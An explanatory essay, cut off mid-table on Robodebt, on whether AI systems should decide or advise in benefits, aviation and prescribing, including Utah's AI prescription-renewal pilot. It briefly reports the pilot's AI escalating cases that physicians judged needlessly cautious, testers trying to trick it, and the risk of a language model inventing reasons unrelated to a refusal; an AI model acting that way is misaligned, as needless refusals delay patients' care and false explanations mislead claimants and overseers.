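# AI That Decides or AI That Advises, and Who Should Adapt to Whom

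## What is the difference between an AI that decides and an AI that advises?

Public authorities and companies use computer systems to help determine who receives a benefit, gets a loan or is interviewed for a job. Some of these systems follow rules that programmers wrote out in full. Others, usually called artificial intelligence (AI), learn patterns from past cases and use them to produce a prediction or a score. Either kind can decide, meaning that its output takes effect directly, or advise, meaning that its output goes to an official first.

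An *automated decision* is one that takes effect without a person having meaningfully judged the case. In an *advisory arrangement*, the AI makes a suggestion and a person decides whether to accept it. An official who signs whatever the system produces has not meaningfully judged the case. Whether a system decides or advises therefore depends partly on how the office works, as well as on the software and the rules.

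### One claim under three arrangements

For example, a woman who lost her job last month applies to her local council for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The council's system compares her form with tax records, finds wages she no longer earns, and scores her claim 87 out of 100, meaning "probably ineligible".

The woman is fictional, but British offices have done similar things. At one time a third of local councils used risk-scoring software on claims for housing benefit and council tax support, according to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group. The Department for Work and Pensions, the UK's benefits ministry, has its own system that flags high-risk housing-benefit claims for officials to check. In June 2024 The Guardian reported that two-thirds of the claims flagged over three years were legitimate. More than 200,000 people had wrongly faced investigation,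 and officials had spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved nothing. The department had justified the rollout with a pilot in which two-thirds of high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount, as Big Brother Watch pointed out in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). A flag led to a check but didn't refuse anyone benefits, so the system only advised officials on entitlement, though it largely decided who would be investigated.

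In the fictional claim, suppose the existing rules require the council to establish what the woman earns now and to give reasons for a refusal. A score of 87 provides neither that figure nor any reasons, so either the rules or the council's use of the score has to change.

Legislators can change the rules to fit the system. For example, they might amend the benefit regulations so that the council may refuse any claim that scores above 80. The system then refuses the woman's claim, and she has to appeal if she wants anyone to hear about the lost job. The score binds her only because a rule gives it force. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) holds that machine outputs can acquire authority through organisational rules, although the system does not have authority in the way a human office-holder does.

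Designers can instead change the system to fit the rules. They might replace the likelihood score with a calculation from current income, have the system request recent payslips, and make it show the grounds for its decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses a very similar case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS says a welfare-eligibility system should recognise claims that fit no predefined criteria, such as those where income records conflict with declared income, and transfer them to a person where necessary. It also warns against assuming that systems do this by default. A system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built a mechanism for handing the case to a person.

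The council can instead let a caseworker decide and treat the score as advice. He sees the 87, phones the woman, reads her dismissal letter and awards the benefit. His decision is an *override*, meaning a human decision that departs from the system's suggestion.

### The stages of a decision

"The system refuses the claim" describes several operations as if they were one. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It splits the work into four stages that an organisation can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

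| Stage | If the caseworker does it | If the system does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | He asks for payslips and the tenancy agreement | It retrieves tax and payroll records |
| Analysing it | He works out what she earns now | It produces the score of 87 |
| Choosing | He awards, refuses or asks for more | It selects "refuse" because 87 exceeds 80 |
| Carrying out | He writes the letter and sets up any payment | It issues the letter and closes the claim |

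A council could automate the first and last rows and leave the middle two to people, which would reduce caseworkers' paperwork and leave the judgement to them. It could instead automate only the first two, as advisory systems usually do. A council that changes the rules and one that leaves the decision with a caseworker can gather and analyse information in the same way and differ only in who chooses. But redesigning the system to fit the rules changes the earlier stages, because the system now requests payslips and calculates from current income.

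Each stage can also be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-level scale for the choice itself. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

The scheme is more reliable for describing what a machine does than for predicting how people will behave alongside it. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the criticism that models based on how humans process information may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The stages can also influence one another. A caseworker who opens a file and sees "87, probably ineligible" starts from a different place than one who sees a tax record and a dismissal letter, even if the third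 row of the table assigns the decision to the caseworker in both cases.

### In the loop and on the loop

A *human in the loop* must act before each decision takes effect, while a *human on the loop* monitors the system and can intervene. People use both phrases loosely, so *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test to distinguish them, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is in the loop. If the decision comes out anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop.

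A caseworker is "in the loop" if the system drafts a refusal and holds it until he clicks "approve". He is "on the loop" if the refusal goes out after 48 hours unless he stops it. The screen may look almost the same in both cases, but if he takes a week of sick leave, claims pile up in the first case and refusals go out unread in the second. Baum and Laux place this break between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, although the numbering makes it look like one more small step.

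Being on the loop covers several kinds of supervision, and some help the woman with the claim more than others. A supervisor who watches refusals before they take effect can stop hers. One who audits last month's refusals can only improve the treatment of later claimants, unless the office also reopens old files. Someone could also set limits beforehand, such as never refusing a claimant whose employment ended within the last three months, and revise them after seeing the results. That limit would protect her without anyone looking at her file.

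The causal test deliberately leaves out how carefully the person reviews each case. A compulsory sign-off puts the caseworker in the loop even if he approves every refusal in two seconds, because no refusal can go out without his click. Approving the system's output without judging the case is *rubber-stamping*, and a rubber-stamped refusal is an automated decision with a human in the loop. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it. That seems right, but only if the supervisor has the time and information to notice a bad refusal, which the perfunctory approver lacks.

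### Formal and real authority

The approver does have a *decision right*, the recognised authority to settle a matter, even against advice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the economists' definition, which is the authority to decide about actions in circumstances that no enforceable contract controls. The reasoning is that nobody can write down in advance what to do in every case, so somebody must hold the right to fill the gaps. Decision rights can also be divided. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, treats authority as specific to an action, so permission to recommend is separate from permission to approve, execute, stop or escalate. In a benefits office, the system might have permission only to recommend, while the caseworker may approve and only his manager may reopen a closed claim.

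*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. A contract, a charter, custom or the law can confer formal authority. Examples of people with formal authority but limited real authority include shareholders who have little control over their board, executives who approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny, and a president who actually controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

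Their model shows how the gap opens without anyone breaking a rule. A superior and a subordinate must choose among projects whose value neither knows at first. The superior can investigate, at a cost, and learns the truth with probability *E*. The subordinate learns it with probability *e* and proposes the project he likes best. The superior's own favourite is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. If she has learned the truth, she picks her own favourite and can ignore him. If she hasn't, she accepts his proposal, because *αB* is better than nothing and a blind guess could turn out much worse. Before the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is

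*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The second term contains the subordinate's real authority. With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, his proposal is accepted based only on his information, even though his superior could have overruled it.

Here the caseworker is the superior and the scoring system is the subordinate. If the system always produces a suggestion (*e* = 1) and the caseworker has time to look properly into one claim in ten (*E* = 0.1), he signs every decision, but the system settles nine out of ten. If he approves every score without looking into any of the claims, he has formal authority over them all but no real authority.

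The same formula explains why he might stop looking. One more unit of investigation is worth (1 − *eα*)*B* to him. If *eα* is 0.95, because the suggestions are nearly always good enough, looking gains him only 5 per cent of *B*. A large caseload discourages him further, because in Aghion and Tirole's model attention becomes more burdensome as the total that a superior gives to all her subordinates rises. If the burden of each further unit rises in proportion to that total, doubling the number of claims halves the chance that he understands any particular one. Urgency has a similar effect. None of this requires him to be lazy or to trust machines too much. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice against other available evidence, is a separate, additional problem.

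A scoring system only partly fits the role of the subordinate in the model, because a subordinate has his own interests and tries harder when he expects to get his way, and software does neither. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to an AI that learns the right answer without effort and a human who has to work for it. In the simplest version, a human who keeps the final say learns the facts with a probability of 1 minus the product of the AI's reliability and a number for how well the AI's choice suits the human. If that number is 0.8, the human finds the answer with probability 0.6 when the AI finds it half the time, and 0.28 when the AI finds it nine times in ten. If the AI had the final say, the human's probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.1. So in the model, keeping formal authority preserves some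 of the human's effort, but a better AI still reduces it. This result is theoretical and not based on data.

When a system has real authority, it may be more accurate to say that the authority belongs to the people who configured it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. It also argues that, with commercial language models, the vendor's training limits which recommendations a customer can get. The experiments concern business decisions, and the evidence for closed commercial models is indirect. But the same reasoning applies to the council, where whoever decided that old wages should count heavily in the score has had more influence on the woman's claim than a caseworker who never opens her file.

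Poland used something close to this arrangement between 2014 and 2019. As GISWatch describes, job centres had a system that scored unemployed people on demographic data and their answers in an interview, then assigned each a profile that determined what help they could apply for. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, the tool was advisory at first and clerks had the final say. Early statistics suggested that they overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. That rate proves little by itself, since clerks would also seldom override a system that was nearly always right. But the office made it hard for clerks to use their right to decide. They seldom overrode the system mostly because they lacked time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

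The caseworker's approval counts as *meaningful human involvement* only if he has the information, competence and authority to change the outcome before the decision takes effect. Courts and regulators test for this in different ways, and the choice of test matters because a caseworker with only a job title and an approval button can pass a weak one.

### Combining the arrangements

A council can use different arrangements for different claims. Legislators could change the rules to let the system award benefit by itself when all the records match. Designers could make the system detect conflicts between records and describe them in plain words. Caseworkers could then decide every claim that might end in a refusal, using the system's analysis as advice. The woman's claim would go to a caseworker because her tax record and her form don't match, and he would have more time for it because he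 would no longer handle the easy awards.

The mixture depends on him using that time. If he approves every suggested refusal, the council is refusing claims by machine, which is the first arrangement, though no legislator has agreed to it.

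## When should regulators change the rules to fit automated decisions?

Suppose the council asks Parliament to let its scoring system refuse claims by itself. The case for agreeing is that lawmakers wrote many rules with a human decider in mind, requiring a licensed doctor, a driver at the wheel or an official who can give reasons. Such a rule can keep out a system that makes fewer mistakes than the person it would replace. That person's mistakes hurt people too, but people seldom count this harm against the rule because they were already living with it before the system existed. Lawmakers should therefore compare the system with the people who do the work now, and change the rule where the system does better.

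In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that the law should recognise a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances she would forbid human intervention. She points to hundreds of bills, reports and executive orders that restrict AI, and finds almost none that require it.

Lobel would compare machines and humans on how well they achieve the desired results, how many people they can serve, how opaque their reasoning is, how easily someone can trace a failure, how much they are likely to improve, and who is liable when something goes wrong. For the woman whose old wages earned her a score of 87, the caseworker gets a better result because he phones her and learns that she lost her job. But he may take weeks to reach her file, a colleague might decide the same claim differently, and neither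 leaves a full record of his reasoning. A council that looked only at the bad score would miss all of this. *The Case for Automation Rights*, Lobel's shorter version of the argument, adds the protection of rights such as equality and privacy. This matters because a system can make fewer errors overall and still concentrate them on one group.

She blames the missing comparison partly on psychology. People favour whatever is already in place, feel losses more keenly than gains, and distrust what seems artificial. These biases may well explain why people resist a good system, but they would lead people to resist a bad one too, so their resistance doesn't show whether the system is good.

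One of Lobel's examples is a California bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and a nearly identical bill in 2024. She supports the 2023 veto because she thinks a human override could make the trucks less safe. She would deal with the threat to the state's 60,000 truckers separately, through measures such as retraining, taxation and social welfare.

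Some of her evidence is weaker than her argument needs. She cites the US road-safety regulator for the claim that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes. The regulator had assigned the last failure before the crash to the driver in 94 per cent of cases, and it warned readers not to treat that failure as the cause. The figure also doesn't measure how many crashes the software would cause. In child welfare, she relies on a study in which algorithmic tools improved caseworkers' work and lowered the risk of invasive investigations. Those tools assisted caseworkers, so the study supports taking a machine's advice but leaves open whether the machine should decide. These problems don't refute the principle that the law should compare people with machines, but that principle can't justify a duty to automate without good evidence about a particular system doing a particular job.

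### How much law stands in the way?

Cary Coglianese, who teaches administrative law at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks fewer rules need changing than Lobel's argument suggests. In his view, American administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions, could accommodate automated adjudication almost as it is.

The obvious obstacle is the duty to give reasons, because a machine-learning system finds its own patterns and its output doesn't usually identify what caused a result. Coglianese answers with a thermometer. An agency that fines a food company for storing perishables too warm has to show that its thermometer reads accurately, and nobody expects it to explain how the thermometer works. An agency could justify an AI system in the same way, by stating what it is for, describing the data it uses and showing that it does the job at least as well as the current process.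 American courts have long deferred to agencies on technical predictions, and he expects them to go on doing so. (In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes, but that is a separate doctrine.)

He doesn't see due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, as much of an obstacle either. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the chance that another procedure would reduce errors, and the burden on the government. A system that makes fewer errors at lower cost does well on the last two. In some places, human adjudicators are also inconsistent enough that their decisions would be easy to improve on. A 2011 study found that among the fifteen most active judges in one office of the Social Security Administration, which runs federal disability benefits, the share of claims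 granted ranged from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent.

The thermometer comparison works less well for a score like 87. Anyone who doubts a thermometer can check it against a second one. Checking a claimant's score requires investigating that claimant, because a validation study shows only how often such scores are right. In 2011 the Houston school district declined to renew more than 200 teachers' contracts because of scores from a secret commercial formula. The teachers had no way to check their scores, so in 2017 a federal court let their due-process claim go forward, and the district settled.

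Coglianese is probably right that US agencies need few new statutes to automate, provided that people can check what the system did in their own case. He accepts that an automated agency could lack empathy, and he would add human contact around the decision rather than guarantee a human decider. If courts recognise any new right, he would prefer a right to human empathy over a right to a human decision. But where a rule names who must decide, as laws on prescribing drugs do, general principles of administrative law won't help, and someone has to change or waive the rule.

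### When pilots must obey the machine

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane approached each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone, with part of his equipment out of service for maintenance, and noticed the danger late. He told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two planes instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed their system but the Russian crew followed the controller, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

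The system, TCAS, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon the aircraft will meet and, if the time is short, tells the pilots to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate to give opposite instructions, which the controller couldn't see. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, and probably also if the Russian crew had followed the controller and the cargo crew had held its altitude. The crews died because one followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A rule about which to follow would have helped even if TCAS had been no better than a controller on average.

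German investigators found the international rules and the manuals incomplete and partly contradictory on this point. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, amended its procedures. A pilot must now follow TCAS even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who hears that a crew is responding to TCAS must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

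This change gives TCAS precedence only briefly, and only over climbing and descending, when the people involved have seconds to act and none of them can see the whole picture. The pilot still flies the plane. The rule works best if both planes carry the equipment. The units must coordinate, and crews must train to respond within seconds. Engineers also had to improve the software. At Überlingen, TCAS kept instructing the cargo crew to descend after the Russian plane had started descending too, and a later version is better at reversing an instruction in that situation.

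Another aviation rule Lobel relies on lets aircraft at high altitude pass 1,000 feet above one another, instead of the 2,000 once required, if their instruments are accurate enough and an autopilot holds their height. She calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule, but pilots still monitor the autopilot and must tell the controller if it can no longer hold height, so they are on the loop by Baum and Laux's test. The permission lapses when the equipment no longer meets the required standard.

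### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Manufacturers of medical software may want to retrain it after regulators have approved it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a device that rarely changes, such as a hip implant, better than software whose manufacturer has new data every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out future changes. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan needs no new application for those changes.

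Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, sets out a protocol covering the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and release of the update, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. For example, the maker of a program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, and promise to release the update only if it still finds at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs in a set of images kept aside for testing. If the maker wants the program to detect pneumonia as well, it has to apply again.

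Such a plan moves the regulator's review to an earlier date but does not address who treats the patient. Many devices with these plans only advise a doctor. The system also has to be predictable enough for its maker to say what will change and what would count as failure, so the scheme does not help a company that wants to keep retraining without limits. Its weakness is that the manufacturer runs the test that the FDA approves.

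### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further and let an AI renew prescriptions, a task that its law reserves for licensed professionals. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules so companies can test products under supervision, an arrangement lawyers call a *regulatory sandbox*. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told reporters that applicants typically argue that legislators would not have meant to block products like theirs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A company called Doctronic launched the AI renewals under such a waiver in January 2026.

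A patient verifies her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it authorises a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 common drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants. It is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

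The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against the AI's renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, and who has no contact with the patient. Once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, that named prescriber will have formal authority over a decision that somebody else's software has made. Doctors' review shrinks in three phases:

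| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Effect on the patient's renewal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal | They can stop it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | They can correct it, perhaps after she has the pills |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month | They will probably never see it |

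Other accounts of the phases differ. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare describes a 10 per cent sample in phase two. The terms may have changed, since the agreement lets the office's director amend the plan in writing, but a patient in phase two would want to know which version applies.

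Doctronic must report monthly how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. Patients keep their right to sue. The agreement runs for twelve months and can be extended once, for up to twelve more. Either side can end it at any time.

Fierce Healthcare reported that after five months the AI had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate for 97 per cent of the recommendations. The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases, and physicians considered 31 per cent of those escalations too cautious. On those figures, the AI needlessly escalated about nine requests in every hundred and recommended about two renewals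 that neither physician would have approved on the information available.

The 97 per cent agreement rate somewhat overstates the system's performance. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. Both physicians also relied on information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a fact it had failed to collect. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, usefully reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

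About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page from the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

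Seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot has been advisory so far. Its results are evidence of how good the AI's advice is, but they can't show what happens when a renewal goes out without a physician's approval.

### Evidence from the seller

A regulator who compares a system with people needs data, and the seller often has most of it. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. Two of the study's authors are the company's founders. High agreement in urgent care is also weak evidence about errors in renewing a blood-pressure drug that someone has taken for years, where the danger may lie in a slow decline in kidney function or a blood test that nobody ordered.

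Supporters can reply that the human process has even less evidence behind it. Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and nobody makes them publish their agreement rates. The state made a similar comparison in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) when it considered whether the AI should have to see patients' health records. It weighed the advantages of access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That is a fair way to judge the AI as long as the state measures ordinary renewals with the same care, because almost any system would look good compared with a general impression that doctors are often rushed.

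A staged permission helps because it produces evidence about the task the system will actually do, in the setting where it will do it, but the early stages are too small to reveal rare harms. If none of the first 250 patients suffers a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, using the statisticians' method of dividing three by the number of cases to estimate the top of the 95 per cent confidence range. After 1,250 patients without an injury, the upper limit is 0.24 per cent, or 240 serious injuries among 100,000 patients. Reporting therefore matters most in phase three, when there are enough patients to reveal rare harms but physicians review the fewest cases. A monthly sample of 5–10 per cent will miss most individual errors, so the state will depend on patients, pharmacists and the company to report harm.

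Staging a trial does not ensure independent checking, because the vendor can still evaluate its own work. Utah has begun an outside evaluation and added third-party validation of the reported data. Until those results come out, the agreement figures are a stronger reason to continue the trial than to remove the doctors.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

In a 2019 article on "cyborg justice", in which judges and AI systems decide cases together, University of Richmond law professor Rebecca Crootof raised another worry, *technological-legal lock-in*. Once someone has translated a rule into software, changing the rule also means changing the software, which makes the law more likely to stay as it is. Judges can gradually reinterpret a phrase like "reasonable care" as society changes, but a system trained on their past decisions will tend to repeat them. If judges rely on that system, fewer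 new decisions will depart from the old ones.

Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, suggest that software could also make law more flexible. They imagine a legislature writing a learning algorithm into a law, for example to allocate vaccines as new data about a disease arrives. The legislature would fix the goal, and the system would keep adjusting the means without a new statute. Designers would also have to define the goal precisely, which might expose trade-offs. But they also see that a law that keeps updating itself could let a long-gone majority keep power over its successors. That seems a serious problem for benefits. An algorithm can adapt to new patterns of fraud, but it won't change its goal when voters come to care less about catching every overpayment and more about paying people on time.

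Regulators can limit lock-in by requiring a result instead of a particular product. Aviation's height-keeping rule, for example, allows any instruments that are accurate enough. The required collision-avoidance system is harder to replace, because planes with a new system would still have to coordinate with thousands that carry the old one. An expiry date also helps. If Parliament let the council refuse claims automatically for one year, the old rule would return unless Parliament acted, so supporters would have to defend the permission again using the results.

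Expiry only works if the old process still exists when the date arrives. A clinic that has stopped staffing its renewals desk can't easily reopen it, and patients who like the service will object to losing it. Permissions can also spread before the first one has produced evidence. Utah had about 40 new healthcare proposals to assess, according to the slides for the licensing board. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health began using AI in October 2026 to issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. The medical risk is low because the list has only eight medicines, all topical, and physicians will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' weekly afterwards. Still, Utah has gone from letting AI renew doctors' prescriptions to letting it write new ones,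 before the renewals pilot has published any results from renewals that no doctor approved first.

### Who pays for the adjustment

When rules change to suit a system, the people around it have to adapt too, and an agreement rate doesn't measure that burden. Doctronic's patients need a camera and a way to prove their identity online. Pharmacists have to spot bad renewals, and from phase two no doctor will have checked those renewals first. If the AI is too cautious, a patient who needs her tablets has to wait for a doctor.

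The people who knew most about prescribing also had little say at the start. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members called for the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that physicians were still checking every renewal. But Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program was a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla had to deal with the board before it launched, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's prescription reviews.

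The reply, again, is that the old arrangement also harms people, and they have learned not to expect better. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary-care doctors in at least some areas, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. For someone who lives two hours from a clinic, a four-dollar renewal at midnight is an improvement even if the software sometimes sends her to a doctor unnecessarily. Lobel would add that governments can compensate the losers directly, as with the truckers, but she gives no reason to expect that they will. A legislature that changes the rule first also loses some of its leverage to make anyone pay compensation.

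When legislators grant a company permission, they can make it bear some of the cost. Doctronic must pay for identity checks and cover claims against the state offices that arise from its work under the waiver. Becker's reported that the company also carries malpractice insurance for the AI. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act also moves responsibility to a company, in this case responsibility for how a self-driving car drives, which would otherwise fall on the person inside. Required reports can show who is still losing out, but only if they break down results by group. Utah plans to measure effects on particular patient populations in the later stages of the pilot.

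Utah's patients also chose to take part and can ask for a doctor at any point, whereas the woman claiming housing benefit has no other council to apply to. If a rule lets the system refuse her, she has to get its mistakes corrected while her rent goes unpaid. The same is true under the UK's relaxed data-protection rule, which permits more automated decisions as long as people can contest them. Parliament could shift that burden by requiring the council to pay her until a person has heard her appeal. The council would then lose money whenever its system wrongly refused someone, so it would have a reason to find those errors before claimants did.

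## What must designers change if the rules stay as they are?

If Parliament refuses to let the council reject claims by score, the council can still automate, but its designers must build a system that meets the existing rules. Lawyers call this *regulation by design*. The law sets a requirement for a computer system, and the people who build the system choose how to meet it. Marco Almada, a legal researcher at the European University Institute, describes this as a kind of delegation in his article in Competition Policy International's *Machine Learning* (2023). The state supervises, and designers work out what the requirement means for their own system, partly because regulators often lack the resources and technical knowledge to do so for every use.

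Some laws leave more to designers than others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to build its data-protection principles into their systems but leaves most of the method to them. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to log events automatically while they run. Designers can choose the technology, but anyone can check whether the log exists.

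### Turning a duty into software

Before a legal requirement such as "give reasons" can be programmed, someone must turn it into a specification, an exact description of what the system has to do. Programmers then make the system behave that way, and testers check that it does. Each step can leave out part of what the law requires.

In the woman's case, the council's lawyers have to decide what counts as a reason for refusing her. "Your claim scored 87" is true but gives her nothing to dispute. "Our records show that your income is too high" is better, though she still can't tell which records. A useful specification would require every refusal to state the condition the claimant failed, the income the council counted, the record and dates it came from, and why the council preferred that record to other evidence, such as her dismissal letter.

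The score can't meet this specification, so the designers have to add a calculation that applies the income rule to dated evidence and stores what it used. If they instead kept the score and had a language model write an explanation for it, the letter would read well but might describe grounds that had nothing to do with the refusal.

The easiest test is to check that each letter contains all the required items, but the invented explanation would pass it. A better test is to change the facts. If the council's stated reason for refusing her is that she earns £450 a week, testers can set her wages to zero and run the claim again. If the system still refuses her and nothing else in her claim justifies refusal, the reason in the letter was wrong. Testers could also show sample letters to people who have claimed housing benefit and ask what they would dispute and what evidence they would send.

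Sheehy and Ng point out in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* that a claimant who is given no reasons may have no way to get a court or tribunal to review her case. They would let a system approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a human administrator, and they would provide an advocate for people whose claims fail. This deals with outright refusals but does less for claimants who are awarded too little, or are overpaid and later asked to repay, unless the office treats those outcomes as refusals too.

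### Rules that translate and rules that don't

Rules on deadlines, thresholds and record-keeping translate well into software. A system can count the days a claimant has left to appeal, compare an income with a limit, and store which version of the software handled a claim. Almada thinks regulation by design works best for requirements that people accept as legitimate, that fit an "if–then" statement, and that designers can change later.

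The word "reasonable" doesn't fit an if–then statement. British councils can usually recover overpaid housing benefit, but not if an official's mistake caused the overpayment and the claimant could not reasonably have been expected to notice. If designers coded a substitute, such as assuming that claimants should have noticed if the council had sent them a letter listing the income it used, the system would treat a retired accountant the same as someone who was in hospital when the letter arrived. Designers could add exceptions for hospital stays and for people who can't read English, but the law uses a broad word so that officials can consider facts nobody listed in advance. A model trained on past rulings would cover more situations, though it would only predict what tribunals usually decide. Designers would probably do better to have the system detect when the question comes up, collect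 the letters and dates, and pass the file to a caseworker.

Whatever the designers do, somebody chooses the reading of the law that goes into the code, and it may be a contractor's analyst working to a deadline. Caseworkers also misread the law, but not all in the same way, whereas a coded reading applies to every claimant at once. Courts and regulators can correct a wrong reading, as Almada says, but thousands of people may have received wrong decisions by then. The council would therefore do well to have an official with legal authority approve each coded reading before launch, and to publish it so that welfare advisers can object.

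Buying the system from a large supplier makes this harder. Almada points out that customers can't change a general-purpose model they rent, while the supplier doesn't know the context in which each customer will use it.

Even a precise rule goes wrong when translated into software if the data don't contain the fact the rule depends on. This happened to hundreds of thousands of people in Australia.

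### Robodebt

Australian social security payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and someone with irregular work may receive a different amount each time. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings.

The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year's fortnights, and compared that average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures. Anyone who didn't send enough evidence in time received a demand for repayment based on the average. The scheme went back as far as 2010–11, and Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, noted that people often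 had great difficulty finding payslips and bank statements from years before.

Suppose a man earns A$2,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly reporting zero income each time. His tax record shows A$33,800 for the year, which averages A$1,300 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| | Fortnights 1–13, working | Fortnights 14–26, on benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
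| What he earned | A$2,600 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigns | A$1,300 | A$1,300 |

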